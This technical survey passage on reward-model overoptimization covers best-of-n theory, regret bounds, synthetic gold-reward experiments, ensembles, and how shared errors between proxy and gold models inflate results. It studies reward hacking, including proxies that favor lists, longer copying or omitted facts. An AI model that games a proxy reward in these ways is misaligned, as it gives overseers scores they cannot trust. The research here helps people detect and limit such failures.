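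Khalaf and colleagues' theorem that the curve has at most one turning point needs an extra condition. They state it for any bounded, non-negative gold reward, but gold(u) = u − 0.8u¹⁰ + u²⁰⁰ is a counterexample. With this reward, the best-of-n curve rises from 0.43 at n = 1 to 0.59 at n = 5, falls to 0.50 at n = 31 and climbs above 1 at n = 1,000. Gui and colleagues prove that the best-of-n curve has no more turning points than gold(u) itself, so the curve turns at most once if gold(u) does.

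A simple case with one turn shows how small the flaw in a proxy can be. Let gold(u) = u − 0.8u²⁰. The gold reward rises with the proxy up to the 86th percentile, where it reaches 0.82, and then drops to 0.2 at the very top. In the upper half of the ranking, only the top 2 percent or so of responses are worse than average, and the proxy puts about 93 percent of random pairs in the right order. Since the integral of uᵏ × n·uⁿ⁻¹ is n/(n + k), the average gold reward is

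n/(n + 1) − 0.8n/(n + 20)

| n | KL (nats) | Average proxy percentile | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| 35 | 2.58 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives n + 20 = 4(n + 1), so the gold reward peaks at n = 5.3, where overoptimization begins. Degradation begins at n = 36, the first whole number at which the gold reward is below its unguided value of 0.462. As n grows further, the gold reward approaches 0.2, its value at the top percentile.

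Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, and gold(u) bent down this far in only six of the 65 combinations. In those six, all of which involved writing code, the eighth of responses that the reward model scored highest were worse than average.

The single-turn result also covers the ideal distribution that multiplies each response's base probability by exp(λ × reward), if gold(u) turns at most once. Under this distribution, the gold reward changes with λ at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and gold rewards among the guided outputs. Strengthening guidance therefore stops helping once the two rewards are no longer correlated among those outputs, even if they are still strongly correlated among unguided ones. Khalaf and colleagues use the same condition to locate the peak of soft best-of-n. The theorem doesn't cover token-level guidance, which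 rescales probabilities at every token, so the frequency of a response depends on more than its total proxy reward. These results don't limit how often the gold curve can turn under token-level guidance.

### How much an imperfect proxy must cost

Another line of theory assumes no particular shape for the errors and studies how well any selection method can do with a proxy of a given accuracy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares a guided system with a comparator, a hypothetical system that answers the same prompt better. The regret is the comparator's average gold reward minus the guided system's, and it depends on two quantities.

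- The reward-model error, ε², is the squared difference between proxy and gold reward, averaged over unguided responses.
- The coverage, C, is the comparator's probability for a response divided by the base model's, averaged over the comparator's responses. If the comparator always gives one particular response that the base model gives 1 percent of the time, C is 100. A high C therefore means that the base model rarely produces what the comparator would.

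Huang and colleagues prove that no selection method can guarantee a regret below

¼ × √(C × ε²)

For any method and any C from 16 up to the largest value the base model allows, some combination of proxy, gold reward and comparator has at least this much regret. With rewards between 0 and 1, ε² = 0.01 and C = 100, the bound is 0.25, a quarter of the whole scale, and more sampling cannot remove it. The regret can be this large because an average squared error of 0.01 is compatible with a proxy that is perfect on 99 percent of responses and off by a full point on the remaining 1 percent, and the comparator may give exactly those responses.

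For best-of-n with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the regret is at most about

C × ln(1/ε) / n + √(n × ε²)

leaving out constant factors. The part that shrinks with n is the risk that none of the candidates is as good as the comparator's response. The part that grows is the cost of the proxy's errors. Best-of-n can make a rare response up to n times as frequent, so it can concentrate on a small set of overrated responses just as the comparator can concentrate on good ones.

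A single setting, n, controls both parts, so even the best n is a compromise. With that n, the guaranteed regret shrinks in proportion to ε to the power 2/3, whereas the lower bound shrinks in proportion to ε. At ε = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, before constants. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the regret does grow with √n, and show that for every n there is a case with a regret of at least about ε to the power 2/3. These are worst cases, so a rising upper bound is not evidence that any particular system's gold curve falls.

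### Limiting how much guidance can favor a response

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, which separates the number of samples N from the guidance strength. A smaller value of the parameter β means stronger guidance.

1. Draw N responses and score them with the proxy.
2. Find the threshold t at which the average of max(0, reward − t) over these responses equals β.
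3. Draw new responses one at a time. Accept each with probability max(0, reward − t) / (highest possible reward − t).
4. Return the first accepted response. If N draws pass without one, return one further draw unfiltered.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and β is 0.1. The threshold is then 0.5, because two responses exceed it, by 0.1 and 0.3, and these amounts averaged over all four responses equal β. The method never accepts the two lower-scoring responses. When drawn, the 0.6 response is accepted 20 percent of the time and the 0.8 response 60 percent. The 0.8 response becomes three times as frequent as under unguided sampling. Even a response with a perfect score would become only five times as frequent, however large N is, while under best-of-n the limit is n. This cap is the method's "pessimism", and it keeps the system from relying too heavily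 on a rare response that the proxy may have overrated.

For large enough N, the regret is at most about √(C × ε²) + β × C + ε²/β, again ignoring constants. Setting β to ε/√C makes this bound proportional to √(C × ε²), which matches the lower bound. Exponential weighting, the basis of the KL-optimal distribution, can fail to achieve this guarantee for any choice of λ.

Overoptimization is still possible under this guarantee. The best β depends on C and ε, which users normally don't know, and if β is too small, the term ε²/β becomes large. For a fixed β, quality can also decline as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but more sampling cannot push it below that level.

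### Why win rate gives a different verdict

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) dispute the conclusion that best-of-n is suboptimal. They argue that squared error is a poor way to judge a proxy trained on comparisons. Doubling all the proxy's scores changes its squared error but not which response best-of-n picks. They also doubt that an average gold reward means much when people only say which of two responses they prefer.

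They therefore measure regret in win rate against unguided responses, and replace squared error with pairwise error, the share of pairs of unguided responses that the proxy and gold rewards rank differently. A pair counts as half a disagreement if only one of the two rewards is tied. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, so no method using the same samples and scores can guarantee substantially less regret.

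Overoptimization remains possible, because their bound on the regret contains the term n × pairwise error × ln(1/pairwise error), which grows with n. The bound is also uninformative for many realistic proxies. Regret in win rate can never exceed 1, but with the pairwise error of about 7 percent in the worked example above, n times the error exceeds 1 from n = 15, even without the logarithm.

Sriraman and Block offer a simpler remedy than InferenceTimePessimism. Their method draws N responses and returns a random one from the top N/M by proxy reward. In the worked example, choosing from the top quarter (M = 4) gives an average gold reward of 0.72 for large N, above best-of-n's peak of 0.67. Drawing more samples does no harm once M is fixed. But M is now the guidance strength, and it can also be too high. Choosing from the top 1 percent (M = 100) gives 0.27, far below the unguided 0.46.

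The two papers' conclusions differ because a win rate does not measure how much better one response is than another. Huang and colleagues' worst cases rely on rare responses with extreme gold rewards, which hardly affect a win rate. Suppose one in 1,000 unguided responses contains dangerous advice, and the proxy gives those responses its highest scores but ranks all others perfectly. Best-of-100 then returns dangerous advice almost 10 percent of the time, about 95 times as often as the base model, yet still wins about 90 percent of comparisons with unguided responses. Whether this counts as success depends on how much worse a dangerous answer is than a mediocre one.

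Each remedy can also fail when judged by the other's measure. Sriraman and Block show that InferenceTimePessimism's ideal distribution can have many times the win-rate regret of their own method, and that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small regret in average reward. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) uses estimated preferences between pairs of responses instead of numerical rewards. No single score can represent these preferences if they are circular, as they may be, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

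On tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, a system's win rate against the base model is ½ plus half the difference in their accuracies. Win rate and accuracy therefore rank systems identically, and a well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal by both measures.

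## Experiments with a synthetic gold reward model

In theory a gold curve can rise throughout, rise and then fall, or fall from the start, so finding out what real reward models do takes experiments. Most of those below use a gold reward model in place of human raters and follow the same steps:

1. Researchers choose a large reward model as the gold reward model and keep it fixed throughout.
2. The gold reward model scores pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the response with the higher score counts as preferred.
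3. A smaller reward model, the proxy, learns from these preferences.
4. Best-of-n or another method optimizes the base model's outputs for the proxy reward, and the gold reward model scores the results.

In these experiments, the gold reward model is right by definition, so any failure comes from the proxy. The experiments don't test how well the gold model represents people's preferences.

### A formula for the rise and fall

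Gao and colleagues introduced this design in 2022. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these pairs to train proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters and kept the rest for testing. The base model had 1.2 billion parameters.

Two formulas fitted the gold curves well, one for each way of optimizing:

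best-of-n: gold gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. (This α has nothing to do with the guidance weight in proxy-tuning.)

For best-of-n, the gain is αd − βd², and its slope is α − 2βd. The slope reaches zero at d = α/2β, so the gold reward peaks there, at a height of α²/4β. It is back at the unguided level at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. (A figure caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but that is where the maximum lies, not how high it is.)

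With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 147 samples.

| n | d | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 8,192 | 2.83 | 0.83 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

This curve is very flat near its peak. Any n from about 17 to 2,800 gives at least 90 percent of the best possible gain, so a user need not find the peak exactly. The flatness also makes overoptimization easy to miss, because a study that stopped at n = 1,000 would have to detect a drop of only 5 percent from the peak. Degradation below the n = 1 reward would begin only at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples per prompt.

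By the same calculation, the gold reward under reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls back to the unguided level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't hold for very small divergences. Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed another constant.

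Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, and the gold scores followed the formula's prediction. This is stronger evidence than a fit to existing data, because a formula with two free constants can fit many curves. However, the test went only 30 percent further along the d axis.

The formula must eventually fail, because it allows the gold reward to fall without limit. Best-of-n can only return responses that the base model writes, so its average gold reward can't be lower than the gold reward of the worst of those responses.

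The smooth curves are also averages over many prompts. Gao and colleagues show which answers a 12-million-parameter proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 it selected "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it selected an answer about a tornado that stirs up sharp debris, with a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it selected a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold score for a single prompt can therefore move against the average trend, and the gold reward model can give a worse answer a higher score.

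### Larger proxies and larger base models

The constants change smoothly with proxy size, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. For best-of-n, β shrinks as the proxy grows, so larger proxies can withstand more optimization and reach higher gold rewards. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted proxies of every size, and only β changed. Gao and colleagues interpret β as mainly the effect of pushing outputs beyond the range of the training data, and its decline as a sign that proxies gradually become more robust as they grow.

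The smaller the guide, the earlier its gold reward curve peaks and the smaller the possible gain, even at the best setting. This weakens the main reason to use a small guide, which is that it takes little compute.

The size of the base model mattered much less. Gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence for base models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. Both similarities held whether the proxy had 12 million or 3 billion parameters. If this holds generally, a developer could find a safe n with a small base model and reuse it with a larger one, but two sizes of one model family are weak evidence for that.

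### How much more preference data helps

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though α and β did not change in a clear pattern. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons left the gold reward unchanged, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

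In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a rule for the effect of data. It builds on their earlier model, in which gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Because the rewards are independent, learning about one response reveals nothing about any other. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If a share p of all responses suits a given prompt, about 2pM of those compared are usable for it, and even a perfect guide can do no better than return the best of them.

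Combining this with the limit that the divergence K sets on any guide gives

gold gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If p is 1 percent and there are 10,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 5.3, so the limit stops rising at 3.3σ, when divergence reaches 5.3 nats (about 545 samples). With a million comparisons, the logarithm is 9.9 and the limit can reach 4.5σ, which is 37 percent higher for a hundred times as much data.

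Aouad and colleagues also prove that a guide can come close to this limit with well-chosen comparisons. One way is to compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which gives a complete ranking. For large K and M, the guide's gain is then within a factor of about √2 of the limit, even when the labels are noisy. But the formula only caps the gain and doesn't imply that a gold curve will turn down, so it doesn't explain overoptimization.

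The experiment is a larger version of Gao and colleagues'. The gold reward model is Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, with 70 billion parameters. The proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The base model is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so the largest proxy is as large as the model it guides. The training prompts came from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, and about a third of them concerned coding. The base model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 300 pairs per prompt and 300,000 in all. The smallest training set had 600 pairs.

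For the test, the base model generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. Aouad and colleagues computed each proxy's gold curve for n up to 8,192 and recorded its highest point.

This peak gain grew very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with noise-free labels, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gain between training sets, compared with 80 percent for a line in √M and 57 percent for a line in M. If the fitted line is right, half of the improvement between M = 600 and M = 300,000 comes by about M = 10,000.

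The evidence for the square-root form is weaker than the evidence for slow growth. For the same proxy, a line in ln M explained 99.0 percent of the variation, and the difference between the two forms was not statistically significant. The square-root form predicted significantly better for the two larger proxies, again with noise-free labels.

The square-root and logarithmic forms are hard to tell apart because they have almost the same shape over this range. If the two curves share endpoints, they differ by at most about 4 percent of the total rise. They would separate only with much more data. Going from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons would add 59 percent of the earlier rise under the square-root form and 74 percent under the logarithmic one.

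Aouad and colleagues also trained proxies on noisy labels, sampled using Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6 percent of the labels. The square-root form explained 95 to 96 percent of the variation, below the abstract's range of 97 to 99 percent. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted slightly better than its square root. Aouad and colleagues suggest that, with noisy labels, the predicted pattern appears only when the training set is larger.

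They repeated the analysis with exponential weighting of the 8,192 responses. The fits were nearly the same, so the slow growth isn't specific to best-of-n.

Several features of the experiment limit what these fits can support:

- The training sets grew by adding prompts, 300 comparisons at a time, so the smallest set covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The benefit of more comparisons is mixed up with the benefit of more varied prompts.
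- Each proxy trained in batches of 600 comparisons and went through its data once. The proxy with the least data therefore made a single training update, and the one with the most made 500.
- None of the test responses appeared in the training comparisons. In the theory, a guide knows nothing about such responses. Real proxies must generalize from one response to another, which the theory represents only loosely through p.
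- If a gold curve was still rising at n = 8,192, the recorded peak is just the last point measured, and the true peak is higher.

The fits also describe the height of the peak, whereas a user choosing n needs to know its position. The theory suggests that the best divergence grows in line with ln(pM), but p is an abstract quantity whose value nobody knows for a real system.

Still, the slow growth fits well with what Gao and colleagues found, and it holds for a gold reward model and proxies from different model families. Unlike in their results, the trend begins at 600 comparisons, with no sign of a threshold near 2,000. Perhaps recent small models start out capable enough to learn something from a few hundred pairs.

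### Noisy labels and ensembles

Real preference data are noisy because people often disagree about which response is better. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, report that annotators typically agree 60 to 75 percent of the time. They repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models and reversed 25 percent of the labels. Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, the base model 1.4 billion, and the proxies 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring these responses for 1,000 prompts took about 700 A100 GPU-hours.

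Within this range, Coste and colleagues found overoptimization difficult to observe at all with clean labels but obvious with noisy ones. A study that trains its proxy on clean synthetic labels may therefore underestimate how early a guide trained on human preferences will fail.

The kind of noise matters too. Under the Bradley–Terry noise that Aouad and colleagues used, a label is likely to flip only if the two responses have similar gold scores. Random flips affect clear-cut pairs as often as close ones, so 25 percent of random flips may do more damage than 33.6 percent of Bradley–Terry flips.

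Coste and colleagues were mainly testing a remedy, which is to use several proxies instead of one. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and tried three ways of combining the scores:

- the average of the five scores;
- the lowest of the five scores, which they call worst-case optimization;
- the average minus λ times the variance of the scores, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimization. (Here λ is the weight of the penalty, and they used 0.5.)

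Suppose five proxies give one response scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give another response 1.5. The second response scores 1.5 under all three rules. Averaging picks the first response, whose mean is 2, even though its one high score may be an overestimate. The other two rules pick the second response, because the first has a lowest score of 1 and a variance of 4, which makes its uncertainty-weighted score 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0.

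With noisy labels, the averaged ensemble still overoptimized, but the gold reward of the two cautious ensembles did not decline at any n tested. At n = 12,500 with 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles had about 75 percent more gold reward than single proxies when labels were noisy and about 30 percent more when they were clean. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why combining reward models reduces the damage from an imperfect proxy.

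The 75 percent figure probably overstates what a careful user would gain, because it compares the systems at the largest n, where single proxies are past their peak. A user with a single proxy could choose a smaller n. The gain also looks smaller as a win rate. When Coste and colleagues compared gold scores prompt by prompt, the ensembles beat single 44-million-parameter proxies about 58 percent of the time, and the averaged ensemble did almost as well as the cautious ones. For proxies of 1.3 billion parameters, the win rate was 72 to 74 percent.

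Cautious ensembles may still overoptimize, even though they showed no decline up to 8.4 nats. The five proxies share their training data and pretrained model, so they may also share errors, and no rule for combining their scores can detect an error that all five make.

### Proxies that never help

An average over several proxies can hide large differences between them. Coste and colleagues plotted their five single proxies separately, and only some overoptimized. A proxy's error on held-out comparisons didn't predict whether it would. In one group, the proxy with the highest error showed no overoptimization, while proxies with lower errors did. Gao and colleagues had suggested that two proxies with equal held-out error would be equally robust, and found weak support for this across different sizes and amounts of data. This relationship seems not to hold for the small differences between random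 seeds.

Khalaf and colleagues examined such differences in more detail, using the responses that Coste and colleagues had released. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 comparisons, with either clean labels or 25 percent random noise, and used four random seeds for each combination. Each of the 32 proxies scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts.

Some gold curves rose and then fell, and this pattern was stronger when labels were noisy or training data was scarce. Others fell from the start, so n = 1 (no guidance) was best. A few fell or stayed flat at first and rose only at large n, a pattern called reward grokking.

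The curves that fell from the start are the most worrying. By the percentile formula for best-of-n, the average gold reward of best-of-2 exceeds that of unguided sampling by twice the covariance between a response's gold reward and its percentile by proxy reward. If best-of-2 already lowers the average gold reward, this covariance is negative, and the proxy's ranking is worse than a random one. Gao and colleagues' formula can fit such a curve only with a negative α.

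Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a proxy's errors may appear sooner when it is trained on more data, which would make the decline immediate. This explanation is speculative, and it fits poorly with the finding by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues that more data helps. With four seeds per combination, chance differences between training runs could also explain much of the variety.

The reward-grokking curves pose a different problem, because a developer who tested only small values of n would conclude that the guide was harmful, while one who tested only large values might conclude that it helped.

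For proxies that helped at first, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the same peak gold reward as best-of-n, and its gold reward then stayed nearly flat as n grew. For proxies that did harm from the start, the best λ was zero. Choosing λ requires gold scores or some other measure of quality, so the method cannot protect a user who has only the proxy.

In a separate experiment, Khalaf and colleagues built the flaw into the proxy. A model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and a reward model trained on human preferences between summaries provided the gold scores. The proxy agreed with the gold scores except among the best 5 to 20 percent of summaries, where it reversed the order. As expected, the gold score under best-of-n peaked and then declined as n grew. Even when the flaw affected only the top 5 percent, a well-tuned soft best-of-n did about 10 percent better than best-of-n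 from about n = 50. Such an experiment can test a remedy, but it can't show how often real proxies have this flaw.

### Guiding chunks and tokens

All of these experiments test selection among finished responses. Zhou and colleagues instead used gold reward models to test guidance during generation, with a pair of 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models as the guide. The base models were two larger GPT-2 models, with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion.

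One task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The gold reward was the log odds that a sentiment classifier gave to "positive". The other task was to summarize Reddit posts. Its gold reward model was a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model trained on human preferences between summaries, which agreed with human choices in 73.6 percent of held-out pairs. The gold models labelled pairs of texts, with some random noise, and Zhou and colleagues used these labels to tune the small model.

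They compared chunk-level beam search with best-of-16 and with adding logits. They fixed W = 4, K = 4 and L = 5 for beam search, without much tuning. For adding logits, they tried five guidance weights from α = 1/4 to α = 4 and reported the best result.

On summaries, beam search clearly beat the other two methods and did almost as well as tuning the large models directly. Most of the unguided large models were already better at this task than the small tuned model, so its guidance improved models stronger than itself. On film reviews, adding logits did best where the vocabularies matched, and beam search came second.

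These results show that a very small guide can produce large gains in the gold reward, and that guidance didn't lower it at the settings in the main comparison. But that comparison gives only one score per method and base model, so it can't show whether stronger guidance would have lowered the reward. On film reviews, the best weight for adding logits was α = 4, the strongest one tried, so the gold reward may still have been rising at that point.

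Additional experiments varied the beam search settings. On film reviews, shorter chunks, which make the guidance stronger, gave higher gold rewards. On summaries, medium-length chunks gave the highest gold rewards.

That decline looks like overoptimization, but Zhou and colleagues report only the gold reward for these settings, so we can't tell whether the proxy reward (the guide's log-probability difference) kept rising. Very short chunks might instead make the search discard partial summaries that would have ended with a high proxy reward, in which case both rewards would fall. Plotting the two rewards together would distinguish between these explanations.

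The best way to divide a fixed amount of computation also differed between the two tasks. With sixteen candidate chunks per step, keeping one partial response (W = 1, K = 16) worked best for film reviews, and keeping eight (W = 8, K = 2) worked best for summaries. W × K is therefore not a sufficient measure of guidance strength.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) distinguishes over-steering from overoptimization in ARGS, a method that adds a multiple of a reward model's score to the base model's log-probability for each candidate token. Earlier work had found that too large a multiple causes over-steering, in which the text degenerates and its reward also falls. The 2026 experiments found no problem at low guidance strength, but they found overoptimization at higher strength, where the average proxy reward rose while the share of comparisons that ARGS won or tied fell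 below 40 percent. The gold signal in these experiments was GPT-4's judgments rather than a gold reward model.

Token-level guidance can promote tokens that the base model would almost never write, a weakness that best-of-n lacks. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes how this happens when the score is the difference between tuned and untuned log-probabilities. Suppose tuning raises the probability of a sensible token from 30 to 60 percent, and that of an absurd one from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The sensible token gains 0.7 in log-probability and the absurd one gains 4.6, so a system that maximizes only this difference picks the absurd one.

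Adding logits to a base model offers some protection against the absurd token, because the base model gives that token a low probability. If the base model gives the two tokens the same probabilities as the untuned guide, the sensible token is still 6,000 times as likely as the absurd one at α = 1. But at α = 4, guidance multiplies the absurd token's odds by 100 million and the sensible token's odds by only 16, which makes the absurd token about 20 times as likely as the sensible one.

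*Alignment-Aware Decoding* avoids this by considering only tokens to which the tuned model gives a reasonable probability. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* instead caps the reward for any single token. With a low enough cap, ARGS showed no overoptimization even at the higher guidance strengths.

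## How the choice of gold signal changes the result

When a gold curve turns down, the gold signal is giving the most strongly guided outputs lower scores while the proxy gives them higher ones. This is evidence of failure only if the gold scores for those outputs are accurate. A gold curve that keeps rising can be just as misleading, because the gold signal may share the proxy's errors.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the gold model's labels and what people want. Their example of such a mismatch is a robot hand that was trained on human feedback and learned to look as if it were grasping a ball without doing so. They also warn that their results might not carry over to real settings, because reward models are substantially correlated with one another. All their reward models, gold and proxy, used the GPT-3 architecture.

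### Two gold models, two peaks

In an earlier worked example, responses at proxy percentile u had an average gold reward of u − 0.8u²⁰. Take this now as their true quality. The subtracted term is the proxy's error, which matters only near the top of the ranking. Two imperfect gold models score the same responses:

- Gold model A shares three quarters of the proxy's error, so its scores average u − 0.2u²⁰.
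- Gold model B notices the whole error but also penalizes a harmless, unusual style that many top-ranked responses have, so its scores average u − 1.25u²⁰.

| n | True quality | Gold model A | Gold model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 18 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| 64 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.80 | −0.23 |

True quality peaks at n = 5, but the peak appears at n = 18 when measured with A and at n = 4 with B. A developer who trusted A and chose n = 18 would lose half of the possible gain. At n = 64, A still shows a large improvement over unguided sampling, although the outputs are worse. B is too pessimistic: it shows outputs becoming worse than unguided sampling at n = 13, but this doesn't happen until n = 36. If A shared 94 percent or more of the proxy's error, its curve would never fall.

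A test on ordinary responses would hardly distinguish the two gold models, because they rank the lowest 84 percent of responses identically. Researchers sometimes reject an automatic gold signal for this reason. *WebGPT* used an automated metric to score plain GPT-3 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. But it used human raters for the WebGPT models, because their answers were unlike those the metric was trained on.

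### When the guide and the gold model have a common origin

A study that guides and evaluates with the same reward model can't detect failure, because best-of-n raises even a score that is pure noise. Partial overlap between the guide and the evaluator, such as shared training data, is harder to notice. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three kinds of proxy in best-of-n up to n = 405. The ordinary Bradley–Terry proxy's selections had the highest proxy scores but the lowest gold scores. The only gold model has 7 billion parameters, and its name refers to Unified-Feedback, apparently the same collection of preferences used to train the proxies. The comparison can't reveal errors that come from that collection.

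*PoEM* (2026) gives an idea of how similar related reward models are. It approximated the scores of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model with a weighted sum of other reward models' scores. Five smaller Skywork models trained on the same preference data together explained 87 percent of the variation in the larger model's scores among responses to the same prompt, while nine reward models from other groups explained 55 percent. The best single model explained 84 percent among the smaller Skywork models and 43 percent among the nine others.

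Shared data is the obvious explanation, but there are others. Two of the five smaller models build on Llama 3.2, a close relative of the target's Llama 3.1. The Skywork models also do better on a standard test of reward models, and accurate models would agree more often even without shared data. Whatever the cause, guiding with a small Skywork model and evaluating with a large one is likely to produce a curve that makes the guidance look better than it is.

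The labels can also cause the reward and the judge to share errors. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that a reward learned from an AI system's labels inherits that system's blind spots. If the same system then judges the guided outputs, it will miss the same errors the reward missed.

A synthetic gold model can also make the proxy look better than it is by labelling more consistently than people do. Coste and colleagues found that this consistency makes overoptimization harder to observe. Gao and colleagues tried sampling labels from the gold model's preference probabilities, but this gave noisier results, so they used labels without this randomness.

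### The same outputs under 25 reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much it matters which training run a reward model comes from. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then tuned each pretrained model into a reward model five times with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, continuing a helpful dialogue, and writing factually consistent news summaries.

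On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Eisenstein and colleagues then used each model for best-of-n and scored its selections with the others. The table gives the average rewards for Reddit summaries chosen by the 3-billion-parameter models.

| n | Score from the selecting model | Models from the same pretraining run | Models from other pretraining runs |
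|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

At n = 64, scores from models in the same pretraining run as the selecting model showed 89 percent of the gain that the selecting model's own scores showed, and scores from models in other runs showed 76 percent. This difference was also present at the two smaller model sizes, so scale did not remove it. At n = 64, two 3-billion-parameter models from different runs picked the same summary 26 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for two from the same run.

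These figures show inflated scores but no overoptimization, since all three columns are still rising at n = 64. For every n from 2 to 64, about 76 percent of the gain also appears under reward models from other runs. The simplest model of random, normally distributed errors predicts such a constant share, and under that model the gold curve never turns down. But even reward models from different runs shared an architecture and preference data, so the last column may also be too high.

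The gold reward declined when Eisenstein and colleagues tuned the base model with reinforcement learning, which moved it much further than best-of-64 did. Their main gold model was T5-XXL, a larger T5 trained on the same preferences as the proxies. On the dialogue task, with single 220-million-parameter proxies, the average gold reward rose to 1.43 and then dropped to −0.35 as the penalty on divergence from the base model weakened.

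Eisenstein and colleagues also asked PaLM-2-Large, a language model that was not trained on those preferences, to compare outputs from before and after tuning. Its judgments showed more overoptimization than T5-XXL's scores did, and win rates fell as divergence grew. They conclude that a gold model trained on the same preferences as the proxies can overestimate performance. But judge models also have biases, so part of the difference might come from PaLM-2.

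### Errors that every ensemble member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues combined five reward models into ensembles. The gains were clearest when the members came from different pretraining runs. When a single 3-billion-parameter proxy selected the best of 64 Reddit summaries, T5-XXL preferred the selected summary to an unguided one 85.3 percent of the time. The rate rose to 87.3 percent when the ensemble averaged members from one pretraining run, and to 90.0 percent when the members came from five different runs.

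Under reinforcement learning, ensembles reduced the damage but did not prevent it. In the dialogue example above, averaging five proxies from different runs raised the peak reward from 1.43 to 1.75, and the reward then fell to 1.22 instead of −0.35.

Ensembles gave little protection against habits that all members rewarded. With 770-million-parameter proxies from different runs, Eisenstein and colleagues found several such habits:

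- In dialogue, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50 percent. In the preference data, it was about 8 percent among preferred and rejected answers alike.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest stretch of text they copied from the post also doubled.
- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes factual errors less likely but tells the reader less.

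Coste and colleagues had been more hopeful, since the gold reward of their cautious ensembles did not decline at any n they tested. But their design could not reveal this kind of failure, because one gold model both labelled the training data and scored the results. If that model had favored lists, the ensemble would have learned to favor them too, and more lists would have counted as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues instead trained on human preferences and then examined the outputs themselves.

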